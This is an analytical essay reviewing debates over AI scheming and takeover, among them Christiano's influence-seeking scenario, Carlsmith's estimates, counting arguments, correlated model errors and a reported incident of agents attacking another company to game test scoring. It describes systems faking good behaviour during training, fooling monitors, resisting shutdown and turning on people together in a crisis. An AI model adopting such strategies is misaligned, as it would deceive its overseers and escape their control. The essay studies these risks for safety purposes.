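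One problem is that if a system behaves well in training only to serve its own goals, training keeps adjusting it and could change those goals. Carlsmith imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps modifying his neurons to make him better at stacking bricks. He might end up obsessed with bricks, or at least wanting to give to very different charities.

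Another problem, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, is that a system's particular goal stops affecting its behaviour once the system is playing along with training. A system whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to make staples would both aim for a high score, so the goal could drift from one to the other. Hubinger and colleagues had instead expected the goal to "crystallize", apart from random drift, because training would put little pressure on a goal that no longer affected behaviour.

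A system would also need a good chance of eventually using its power. If it is too weak to escape human control itself, it would have to shape the values of its successors, which is much less direct. But a very ambitious system might accept poor odds, and so might one that loses little by playing along. AI systems might also have similar enough values to work on each other's behalf, so protecting one particular goal would matter less.

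Carlsmith gave a gut estimate of about 25% for the probability of scheming in a system that is somewhat better than humans and trained with the basic methods of 2023 on varied, long-term, real-world tasks. The estimate assumes that the system coherently pursues goals and understands its situation.

### Can gradual training turn a system into a schemer?

Carlsmith considers two ways a long-term goal might arise. It might appear during training because it happens to go along with good scores, and start to motivate scheming once the system understands how training works. Or the system might already understand training while pursuing an imperfect version of the intended goal, and turning the system into a schemer might be the easiest way for training to improve its score. Christiano raised this second possibility when he took back some of his reassurance.

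Training offers some protection against a long-term goal that appears early. Until the system knows that it is in training, such a goal lowers its score whenever the goal leads it to give up something now for a later benefit. Developers could strengthen this protection by looking for situations that tempt the system to make such sacrifices. But they would have to do this before the system understood that it was in training, and they may not know when that will happen.

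Turning a system into a schemer later on is difficult for a different reason. Training works through tiny changes, each of which has to improve the score, and a half-formed interest in the distant future might not improve it. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously but isn't confident in it, because people have had similar intuitions that evolution couldn't produce eyes.

He also points out that by this stage, training has already pushed the system close to the intended task. Suppose developers reward it for collecting gold coins and it has learned to collect any round gold object. Correcting this might take only a small change, while making it a schemer could require redirecting a messy set of habits and impulses towards the distant future and adding new reasoning that connects that future to its current score.

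Christiano's claim that the two changes would be equally good therefore seems hasty. They might raise the score by the same amount, but training may find one much more easily than the other. Carlsmith still found the possibility worrying, because so many goals could motivate scheming that one of them might be close to wherever the system starts.

### The argument from counting

Christiano's reason for fearing this is a short version of what people now call the counting argument. To score well at collecting gold coins, a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal: the coins, something that nearly always goes along with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, and would still collect the coins. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so training will probably produce a schemer.

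Carlsmith doesn't accept this strict version, because training may favor some goals over others. Suppose a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Bob probably ate at a Chinese restaurant if he chose at random, but not if he much prefers Mexican food. Similarly, even if 2¹⁰⁰ goals motivate scheming for every one that doesn't, the two kinds of system would end up equally likely if something about training halved the relative odds of scheming at each of 100 steps. Carlsmith gives more weight to a weaker, "hazy" version, in which there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so people should take the possibility seriously unless they have a reason to think training avoids it.

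Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that networks memorise their training examples and learn nothing general, because many functions fit those examples perfectly and give wrong answers to everything else. In one of their examples, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that gets those 992 sums right gets most of the others wrong, but the network generalised.

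Networks can learn the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on new data. These networks got nearly all of their training examples right but did about as well as chance on new ones. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5% accuracy on new data, even though bad solutions existed close to the ones it found.

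Belrose and Pope conclude that not knowing which possibilities training prefers is no reason to treat them all as equally likely. They think their criticism also applies to the hazy argument, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper, replied that the parody should count settings of the values inside a network, since those are what training adjusts. Far more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. Suppose a network has 20 values that can each be 0 or 1. If a function depends on only 5 of them, the other 15 can take any value, so 32,768 settings produce it. Only 32 settings produce a function that depends on 15. The simple function is about 1,000 times as common, so counting settings predicts that networks will generalise.

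This justifies counting as a method but doesn't yet establish the conclusion about scheming. That would require counting the network settings that lead to each kind of motive, and Hubinger admitted that people don't understand networks well enough to do this.

Carlsmith answered the parody differently. Good generalisation would be evidence against scheming if whatever makes networks generalise also made them avoid scheming. But if networks generalise because of a preference for simplicity, that preference might not prevent scheming. A schemer can pursue one simple goal during and after training, and act differently only because its circumstances have changed.

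Belrose and Pope give two reasons to think that networks avoid scheming in particular. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could get away with something. They also argue that scheming takes chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to implement because a deep network is, in their view, made up of shallow ones. This second reason is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because they can spread a long chain over many steps.

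### Do AI systems have goals of the right kind?

Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI system has an inner goal that could differ from its behaviour. They think it learns habits that different situations trigger, and that "goal" is a word people use to describe the resulting pattern of behaviour.

They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a second model considers least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They don't expect the system to choose blackmailing the hospital's administrator, even if it considers an enormous number of plans. They think it would more likely choose a plan that fools the second model, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never performing the surgery.

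That failure is plausible, and much closer to Part I than to Part II. But the hospital system only ranks plans by features of past cases, and has no information about being trained. Carlsmith replied that people do buy flights to New York because they want to go there. He thought that if AI systems plan as strategically as people, they have goals in a strong enough sense for the argument. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger idea if they don't have such goals.

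### The debate since 2025

The argument resumed in the comments under Belrose and Pope's essay after the release of GPT-5. One reviewer cited a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an AI system learned to play a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The system learned to go right rather than to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, the system learned to collect it. A huge number of bizarre goals would also have fitted those levels, but training produced none of them.

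The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this is poor evidence about systems that understand their training. For those systems, every goal fits the training data, because giving the right answers for now is the best way to achieve any of them. No added example could rule out a goal like making paperclips. Byrnes agreed that counting provides negligible evidence if such systems aren't a realistic prospect. The reviewer had given the essay a "very grudging" +9 and lowered it to +1 after reading his comment.

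*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) returns to the problem of what to count, using a nineteenth-century puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the edge, then draw a random straight line across the circle. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer depends on what "random" means:

| How to choose the line | Chance that it is longer |
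|---|---|
| Join two random points on the edge of the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the middle of the line | 1/4 |

The share of possible AI goals that are dangerous depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. A commenter objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share under almost any division. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't that hard for a selection process to favour legs. The author still accepted that counting provides some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how training works.

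The counting argument seems to be a reason not to dismiss influence-seeking, but it can't support a probability of 25%, nor can the parody support one of 0.1%. Christiano's "I don't know" reasonably summarized what the theory could show in 2019, and these later arguments haven't led to a much more precise answer.

### Does influence-seeking take too much computation?

A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested that influence-seeking might need more computation than simply doing the task. If so, developers could partly suppress it by rewarding systems for using less computation.

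Carlsmith considers the extra reasoning that scheming requires one of the better reasons for comfort. A schemer has to work out that a high score today serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether it has a chance to escape. Developers could make this reasoning a bigger disadvantage by putting systems under time pressure, requiring them to reason in notes that people can read, and making real opportunities to escape harder to tell apart from traps.

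On the other hand, a schemer might save space in the network by having a simpler goal. Carlsmith estimates that the saving is tiny. Suppose a network with a trillion adjustable values uses at most 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a millionth of the network. A capable schemer would need to understand honesty anyway to fake it. Carlsmith expects the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning to outweigh the benefit of its simpler goal, but says that neither may have much effect on what training produces.

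Byrnes thought the extra computation required might be almost no evidence about very capable systems. Anyone who worries about such systems already assumes that training has made them good at planning and deception, so those abilities no longer count as extra computation.

Rewarding speed could also backfire. Hubinger and colleagues point out that pursuing a proxy is often quicker than pursuing the intended goal. Evolution gave people a dislike of pain, which is much easier to act on than a desire to spread their genes. Without that dislike, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Rewarding speed might therefore discourage deception but encourage the faulty proxies of Part I.

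### Selecting for systems that "seem nice"

If training does sometimes produce influence-seekers, developers could test for good behaviour and give more responsibility to the systems that pass. Christiano objects that this makes seeming nice the best strategy for gaining influence, and that careless testing could make things worse.

In a made-up example, a company has 900 straightforward systems and 100 that seek influence. Each test rejects 10% of the straightforward systems because they make honest mistakes. The influence-seekers anticipate the tests and all pass. After ten tests, about 314 straightforward systems remain, and the share of influence-seekers has risen from 10% to 24%. If each test instead caught 20% of the influence-seekers, only about 11 would be left after ten tests, or roughly 3% of the total. Testing reduces the share of influence-seekers as long as they fail more often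 than straightforward systems do.

Punishing bad behaviour has a similar problem. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes an AI system that breaks a server and gets a low reward for it. The system might learn not to do such things, or it might learn to stop people from finding out. Both would avoid the low reward, and he thought it very unclear which one training would produce. He rated the kinds of failure in the talk as fairly plausible, in the "tens of percent", and thought that experiments would probably give clear evidence in advance if the problem was real.

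Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems". They work only while the checker can tell when a system is just pretending to behave well. If AI becomes more sophisticated than people, he argues, people will have to automate the checking. If they train AI systems to do it, some of those systems may also behave well just to gain influence. A monitor could report a hundred small frauds to earn people's trust and then ignore a large one.

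Inspecting a system's internals could help, because it wouldn't rely on the system's behavior in tests. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that the inspector may have to be better at finding problems than the system is at hiding them. Developers might need a third optimizer to train such an inspector, which could bring back the same problem one level up.

This is a reason to distrust automated monitors, but not to assume that they will fail. Developers can give a monitor a narrow job, test it on cases where they already know the answer, and use a weaker model that is less able to plan ahead. Tobias Baumann commented that people, companies and other organisations also regularly seek influence, and that they can usually be kept in check to some degree. This comparison is encouraging as long as overseers understand roughly as much as those they oversee, but Christiano expects that people overseeing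 AI will not.

As a precaution, Christiano suggests that developers could avoid training a whole system only on its final results, so that people understand more of the reasoning inside it. This might make influence-seeking less likely to appear, but he thinks that once it exists, a complicated world of many interacting systems gives it more ways to grow.

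## Why would the systems turn on people together, and in a crisis?

An influence-seeking system that survives training has little power at first, so it makes itself useful. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagines one such system running a service that earns money for its owners and itself, and another giving officials sensible advice so that they consult it more often.

Occasionally a system fails badly. In one of Christiano's examples, people catch a law enforcement system misbehaving and try to shut it down, and it starts seizing resources to defend itself. People broadly understand the danger, but they don't know how large the overall risk is, and reducing it may be expensive. Christiano suspects they won't do much until there is a clear warning shot, a failure serious enough to prompt a response but small enough to recover from. There may never be one, because people who are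 good at stopping small failures early may not see any medium-sized ones.

Eventually, society could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems stop behaving as intended at about the same time. A shared flaw makes simultaneous failures much more likely. Suppose a hospital relies on three systems that each fail on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a flaw that all three share, they fail together about once every 1,000 days.

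Christiano expects the systems to turn on people during a crisis because society is more vulnerable then, so that is probably when recovery first becomes impossible. The shocks of the crisis also set off the first failures. Each failure makes conditions stranger for the other systems, so more of them go wrong. Fear and the breakdown of normal incentives cause people to fail too.

At the time, this might be hard to distinguish from an ordinary disaster, or from a war, since many humans would probably sympathise with the AI systems. Christiano thought the main difference was that the influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards. He found it hard to see how people could withstand such a failure without a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines.

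### Orders that nobody carries out

In Christiano's quieter version, police forces, government offices and armies automate until their leaders' control depends on a complicated system. Military leaders whose orders have no effect may panic and respond forcefully, but their response depends on the same kind of system and may fail the same way. Influence-seeking systems could also take over quietly through legal means or manipulation.

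In his 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano said AI systems would by default run most of the militaries that mattered. He imagined a world of 10 billion humans and 100 billion AI systems with roughly human abilities. If people realised that delegating to AI had gone badly, they might find that the systems had already taken over the means of delegating to anyone else. Whether this led to violence would depend partly on how people responded. If they tried to turn the systems off, a violent conflict could follow, or the systems could manipulate them into changing their minds.

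A crisis is therefore a likely trigger in Part II, but not a necessary one.

### Mistakes and betrayals

Christiano gives two reasons for the systems to go wrong together, and he doesn't clearly separate them. He first says that influence-seeking systems stop behaving as intended because their incentives have changed. He then describes a cascade in which systems fail because conditions have become too different from those they were trained in.

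An AI system that manages a city's electricity might lose half its sensors in a cyberattack, which never happened in training, and cut off a hospital by mistake. This system has no hidden goal and just performs badly in unfamiliar conditions. A different system might understand the attack perfectly and cut off the hospital to keep the authorities busy while it takes control of the neighbouring grids.

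People can prepare for the mistake by testing systems in unusual conditions and keeping simpler backups, and they can restart the system once things return to normal. These precautions work less well against the betrayal. An influence-seeking system would behave well in an emergency drill if it realised that misbehaving would gain it nothing, and restarting it wouldn't change its goals.

The two causes could also work together. If honest mistakes create enough disorder, a fairly small number of influence-seeking systems could take advantage of it. The causes also overlap somewhat, because training may never have included a world in which good behaviour is no longer rewarded.

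Still, the end of Part II depends on systems deliberately turning against people. If every failure were a mistake, the result could be a terrible accident, but no system would be trying to stop people from recovering.

### Would the most influential systems police the others?

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Richard Ngo questioned whether incentives would change in the way Christiano described. He argued that the influence-seeking systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other and make society more robust. He compared the systems turning on people together to a coup by every world leader at once. Society might already be unable to recover from such a coup, but it is unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate and make commitments that still bind them afterwards.

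Wei Dai wasn't sure what Christiano meant either, but suggested that a catastrophe might eventually offer the systems a faster or more certain way to gain influence than following the rules. They might predict that people would otherwise coordinate to take back the systems' influence. They might also expect to seize a lot of human property during the catastrophe, or expect frightened people to give them more power in return for help.

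Dai also doubted that the systems would need strong coordination. He gave the example of China's warlord era, which began in 1916 after the central government lost much of its authority. Many military commanders broke away and ruled their own regions without any binding agreement between them. Dai thought that today's leaders, especially in rich democracies, don't launch coups because they already have power and can't see what more they would gain.

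The warlord era is a good example of powerful subordinates turning on their superiors at about the same time without a shared plan. But the commanders already controlled their own soldiers, whereas AI systems would control military forces only if people had automated their armies. The commanders also spent years fighting each other, so the example is weaker evidence about whether a group of AI systems could keep power from people permanently.

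Ngo replied that the key issue was whether enough systems could coordinate to cause a catastrophe and benefit from it, despite opposition from other systems. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company does today, and fairly easy if each had about as much as a country. A company trying to seize power would have to overcome the police and the army, whereas a country has its own police and army.

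Dai asked whether AI systems wouldn't eventually pass that threshold if alignment remained unsolved. He saw one main alternative, in which the systems expect to end up controlling most of the universe anyway and see no reason to cause disruption. But he considered this almost as bad, because people would still lose most of what they could have achieved. Ngo answered that the systems would probably pass the threshold, though he was quite uncertain. He was mostly questioning whether things would turn out badly in this particular way.

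### When does turning pay off?

An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement between Ngo and Dai. Suppose an influence-seeking system values continued cooperation at 1, a successful turn against people at 3 and a failed one at 0. If a turn succeeds with probability *p*, its expected value is 3*p*, so the system turns when *p* is greater than one third.

Suppose also that each system that takes part adds 0.1 to the chance of success. Three systems have a 0.3 chance, which isn't enough, but four have a 0.4 chance, which is. If a crisis adds another 0.3, a single system has a 0.4 chance and will turn on people by itself.

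In calm times, whether each of the four systems should turn depends on what it expects the other three to do. If it turns alone, its chance of success is only 0.1. Suppose the other three will either all join or all stay loyal. The system should then turn only if it puts the probability of their joining above seven ninths, or about 78%. In the crisis, it should turn whatever it expects them to do. This supports Dai's view that systems could turn together without strong coordination, because the same event changes the incentives for all of them.

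Ngo's objection changes the numbers. A system that already has a lot of influence might value cooperation at 2 instead of 1, and would then turn only if its chance of success were above two thirds. Other systems might also defend people, with each defender subtracting 0.1 from the chance of success. The table shows how many systems have to take part before turning is worthwhile:

| Situation | In calm times | In a crisis |
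|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is worth 1 and nobody defends people | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperation is worth 2 and nobody defends people | 7 | 4 |
| Cooperation is worth 1 and three systems defend people | 7 | 4 |

With either change, a crisis still makes turning easier, but the systems have to coordinate again.

The example leaves out the risk that more participants make a plot easier to discover, and the fact that they would have to share what they gained. It also assumes that a crisis affects only the chance of success. But people might need AI systems so badly during a war that they would offer them more for cooperating, or they might become suspicious and start shutting systems down, which would make cooperating with people worth less.

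The example also assumes that the systems are neutral about risk, meaning they care only about average results. Ngo noted that real ones might not be, and a cautious system would need better odds than one in three. Other unknowns he listed included how the balance between attack and defence changes, how many powerful systems are mostly aligned, how the systems govern themselves and how compatible their preferences are with ours.

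The example also assumes that each system knows its odds. The LessWrong user niplav was somewhat sceptical of Part II because it seemed to require a lot of coordination between systems of different intelligence. Each would have a reason to turn before the others did, but early attempts would make people more likely to respond.

### How alike will the systems be?

A system could more easily predict what the others would do if they were all copies of the same model. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (Hubinger, 2020) argues that advanced AI systems would probably be very similar, especially in how well aligned they were.

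His reasoning was mostly about cost. Training the first advanced system would take far more computing power than running it, so its developer could afford to run many copies. Most other organisations would find it cheaper to buy or license that system than to train their own. A government that didn't trust a foreign system might train a rival, but it would probably copy the method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be expensive. Developers would then use these systems to help build the next generation, which would probably be about as well aligned as the last.

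Hubinger therefore expected either nearly all advanced systems to be aligned or nearly all to be misaligned. If they were misaligned and deceptive, he thought they could easily coordinate to wait for the best moment and then all turn on people at once. There would be no aligned systems to police them, which makes Ngo's objection much weaker. But by the same argument, developers might solve most of the problem by properly aligning the first advanced system.

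A commenter disagreed that similar methods would lead to similar alignment, because developers fine-tune models, or train them further, for particular jobs. The commenter expected fine-tuning to affect alignment and to vary a lot from job to job. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mostly specifies which task to do. He didn't expect fine-tuning to change whether the model is really trying to do the task.

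The commenter also pointed out that humans are very similar to each other and still fail to cooperate. Even two identical systems could come into conflict if each wanted influence for itself. For example, both might want to control the same power station. Hubinger expected AI systems to be much more alike than humans are, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. Being alike helps systems predict each other, which could be enough for them to turn on people at the same moment, but they might not agree on what to do next.

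### Do today's models fail together?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models make the same mistakes by comparing 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

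Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

This makes it harder to use one model as a backup for another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. But a majority vote among them was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

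Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these people may have been poor candidates, so the result isn't purely a measure of shared mistakes. But it shows how separate institutions can all reject the same person when their AI systems rank applicants similarly.

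Choosing models that differ could help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much two models' writing had in common by compressing their answers together, since shared patterns make text easier to compress. They also checked how often 38 models made the same mistakes on ten unrelated sets of tests. On a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167, compared with 0.086 for the most different pairs. The overall relationship was modest, and differences in the meaning of the models' answers barely predicted shared mistakes, so a user can't just pick models that seem to say different things.

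This evidence is about mistakes rather than deliberate betrayal. Two models can get the same legal question wrong without sharing a goal or choosing to fail. But shared mistakes can also make it harder for models to police each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. An AI monitor could overlook a dangerous action for the same reason, even if it wasn't colluding with the system it monitored.

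There is less evidence of AI systems acting together against people's wishes, but one case involved many of them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents gradually joined an attack on another AI company in July 2026, most commonly to learn how to trick the scoring of a test they were taking. The attack was closer to Part I than to Part II because the agents sought a good score rather than lasting influence. Still, they joined step by step, as in Christiano's cascade, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible.

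### Would people get a warning?

Hubinger thought people were unlikely to get a warning shot for deceptive alignment. A deceptive system might turn on people too early if it expected a rival with different goals to act first, or expected people to replace it with a system that wanted something else. If all the systems had similar goals, they would have less reason to act early and could wait until they were likely to succeed.

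The commenter who had disagreed with Hubinger about fine-tuning thought a warning could come in several other ways. A system might be too incompetent to hide its deception, it might try a plan and get caught, or a researcher might demonstrate convincingly that it was misaligned. The commenter didn't think similarity between systems made much difference to these kinds of warning.

Another commenter defended Hubinger by distinguishing the ability to take over the world from the abilities to deceive people and to know whether a takeover would work. If AI systems learn to deceive people and judge their chances before they are able to take over, they won't try until they are likely to succeed. The first commenter answered that systems might deceive people about smaller things in the meantime, such as by tricking a chief executive into giving them all of a company's money. The defender objected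 that the executive would probably try to get the money back and shut the system down, so a system that plans ahead might not do this either. The first commenter replied that people deceive each other all the time despite such risks.

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a warning shot. The first commenter would count deception that developers caught during training if it could convince experts. The defender had been thinking of something that killed someone or cost millions of dollars. Hubinger agreed that similarity wouldn't stop developers from finding problems in the lab, but said there was a difference between studying reactor meltdowns and having Chernobyl as an example.

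By the first commenter's standard, the attack by OpenAI's agents was probably a warning shot, at least about AI systems that cheat. In response, Forlini reports, OpenAI now monitors its agents more closely and is strengthening their isolation during tests. But this is the kind of repair that worried Christiano, because fixing each visible failure could leave people with less warning of a larger one. Developers should still fix failures, but they could also treat each one as evidence about systems that haven't failed yet, and check whether those have the same problem.

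### Is the scenario too vague?

Around 2020, Ngo returned to the comments on *What failure looks like* with a broader complaint. He had remembered the post as giving examples of what influence-seeking agents might look like, but found on rereading that "it's all very vague". He couldn't tell from the description of the cascade what the automated systems would be doing, or what separated a recoverable shock from an unrecoverable one. He asked whether AI would need to control armies or only basic infrastructure, and how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from targeting them one at a time. He said he now considered the scenario less likely.

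Rohin Shah agreed that "What Failure Looks Like" lacked concrete details, but still found it a much more compelling description of the future than most stories, which tend to assume that people ignore the problem. He thought Part II in particular was a good abstract description of what he was trying to prevent.

Ngo's criticism seems right about the point of no return, which Christiano never defines even though it matters a great deal to the story. A more specific claim might be that a country has passed this point if it couldn't supply food, water and electricity for a month without its AI systems. People could check a claim like that in advance and also use it to decide what to keep under manual control.

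Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gave a more detailed picture in *Catastrophe through Chaos* (Hobbhahn, 2025). His default scenario had been something like Christiano's, except that deceptive systems would become important much earlier, but he now expected something messier. In his story, developers can align AI well enough for it to be extremely useful, but they don't know how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Superintelligence is between six months and three years away, and at least three companies are within six months of each other.

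Hobbhahn thought several dangers would grow at the same time. Countries that feared falling behind could go to war, or someone could use AI to develop a pandemic. A company, a government or a misaligned AI system could become powerful enough to seize control. He compared the situation to a powder keg and thought it would be very hard to predict which part would explode first. Everyone would behave plausibly given their incentives and the time pressure, and would blame somebody else for the race.

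In Part II, a crisis matters mainly because it gives influence-seeking systems an opportunity. In Hobbhahn's story, the crisis could itself be the catastrophe, even if no AI system turned on people. His story also has plenty of warnings, with AI systems regularly deceiving their users and trying to switch off their safeguards. Some failures kill people, but no single failure seems bad enough to justify drastic action. Developers compare the deaths to accidents with self-driving cars and argue that the benefits outweigh the harm, and Hobbhahn thinks they are right about the early systems.

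This is at least as plausible as Christiano's suggestion that the warnings never come, and it would be harder to fix, because better detection wouldn't help people who had already decided to accept the risk. But *Catastrophe through Chaos* doesn't meet Ngo's demand for a scenario that narrows down what to expect. Hobbhahn called his own story unsatisfying for a similar reason. Without one main cause, he found it really unclear what to work on.

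## Why does the story leave out nanotechnology and self-improving AI?

When Christiano published *What failure looks like*, the best-known account of AI catastrophe relied on nanotechnology and AI that improves itself. His essay mentions neither and doesn't explain why. His other writing and his replies to readers suggest that he expected people to lose control before AI needed either one, and that he wanted a story readers could accept without believing in them.

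### The older scenario

The older account comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized it. In its usual form, one AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself. Each improvement helps it find the next, so it soon becomes far more intelligent than any human. It behaves well while people can still stop it. Then it invents new technology, often nanotechnology (machines the size of molecules), and uses it to overpower everyone at once.

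Self-improvement explains how one system could get so far ahead that no rival AI, company or army could resist it. Nanotechnology is a reply to the objection that a computer program has no soldiers or factories.

Christiano's story doesn't need nanotechnology or self-improving AI. People put AI systems in charge of companies, police forces and armies, so the systems don't have to invent a way to act in the world. No single system has to become far more capable than the rest, because many of them already hold power.

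Bostrom described the speed of self-improvement with a ratio:

*rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the first improvement takes a year and each improvement doubles the speed of research. If all improvements are equally hard, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three, and any number of them fit into two years. If each improvement is twice as hard as the last, every one takes a year and there is no explosion.

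MIRI's researchers still hold much of this view. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that AI won't stop at the human level. They point out that in Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

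Christiano kept one important part of the older scenario, the "treacherous turn". This is Bostrom's term for an AI system cooperating while it is weak, then turning on people once it is strong enough. A reviewer of Christiano's essay described Part II as a treacherous turn that happens piecemeal, in many systems across society.

### The case for a slow takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

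Christiano proposed a different test in February 2018. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and over eight years before it doubles over two. Much of what he calls slow would be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

A made-up example shows how abrupt a slow takeoff could feel. Human work produces 100 units and grows by 3% a year, while AI output starts at 1.4 units and triples every year.

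| Year | Output from human work | Output from AI | Total | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 4.2 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 226 | 54% |
| 5 | 116 | 340 | 456 | 102% |

Total output more than doubles in the first four years and then doubles again in the fifth, so this is a slow takeoff. Even so, the economy takes about four years to go from fairly ordinary growth to doubling in a single year.

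In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Someone will therefore probably build slightly worse AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, and the slightly worse AI would already transform the economy and the military. He expected economic growth to reach perhaps 50% a year before it reached 100%, with years rather than months or decades between AI that could produce the first rate and AI that could produce the second.

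Christiano thought that he and people who expected a fast takeoff disagreed mostly about what the world would be like when powerful AI arrived. He imagined a world where "everything is already going crazy", while they imagined one that looked roughly like 2018. This is why AI is widely deployed in both halves of his 2019 story.

Christiano had described a fast takeoff as growth jumping from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky rejected this framing in a 2021 discussion, saying he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected to measuring takeoff by economic growth, because AI could put the world past the point of no return before growth speeds up. Christiano wasn't certain that takeoff would be slow. When he and Kokotajlo compared estimates, he put the probability at 70% and Kokotajlo put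 it at 30%.

### A story for readers who doubt the rest

In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai argued that AI could go wrong in so many ways that no single story was likely to cover most of the risk. Christiano answered that two of the problems Dai added would make his own two worse without changing their basic shape, and that three others were not about intent alignment as such. He thought it was particularly important to understand failure under "business as usual", because people could then separate doubts that there is any risk from doubts about aggravating factors such as a fast takeoff, a war or widespread negligence.

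The best explanation for the missing nanotechnology is probably that a reader who thinks molecular machines are impossible may dismiss a story that depends on them, along with the whole idea that AI could take control. A police system that suppresses complaints is harder to dismiss as impossible.

Dai worried that with this approach, a vivid story about one risk would stick in readers' minds, and they would come to think it was the main or only risk they had to worry about.

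Christiano allowed for a fast takeoff, in which both problems would occur inside one AI laboratory. For example, if thousands of AI agents were doing a lab's research, some might learn to make results look good, which could leave the staff unable to tell whether their safety tests still work. This is Part I on a small scale. Other agents might behave well to get access to the next model's training, as in Part II. The lab would have much less time to notice either problem than a society would.

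### The dispute over robot armies

Carl Shulman, who doubted that the world of Part I could last, also complained in the comments that Christiano's wording would lead readers to wrongly conclude that no robot army ever seizes control in the story. He thought the AI systems would end up controlling or creating the military forces that matter, and that people couldn't fight back after that even if they united.

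Shulman's evidence was an article by Dylan Matthews for the news site Vox. Matthews wrote that Part I envisions "human irrelevance," not exactly extinction. His version of Part II ended with a societal breakdown, after which persuasive machines kept giving advice that some people would follow. He also explained influence-seeking as getting better at influencing people, the way a startup founder has to influence investors.

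Christiano agreed that Vox had misunderstood Part II, and said he should change the word "influence" because it probably gave people the wrong idea. He also noticed that Matthews had wrongly described the concern as influence-seeking making a system worse at its intended job. Christiano's concern was that such systems would eventually be in conflict with people.

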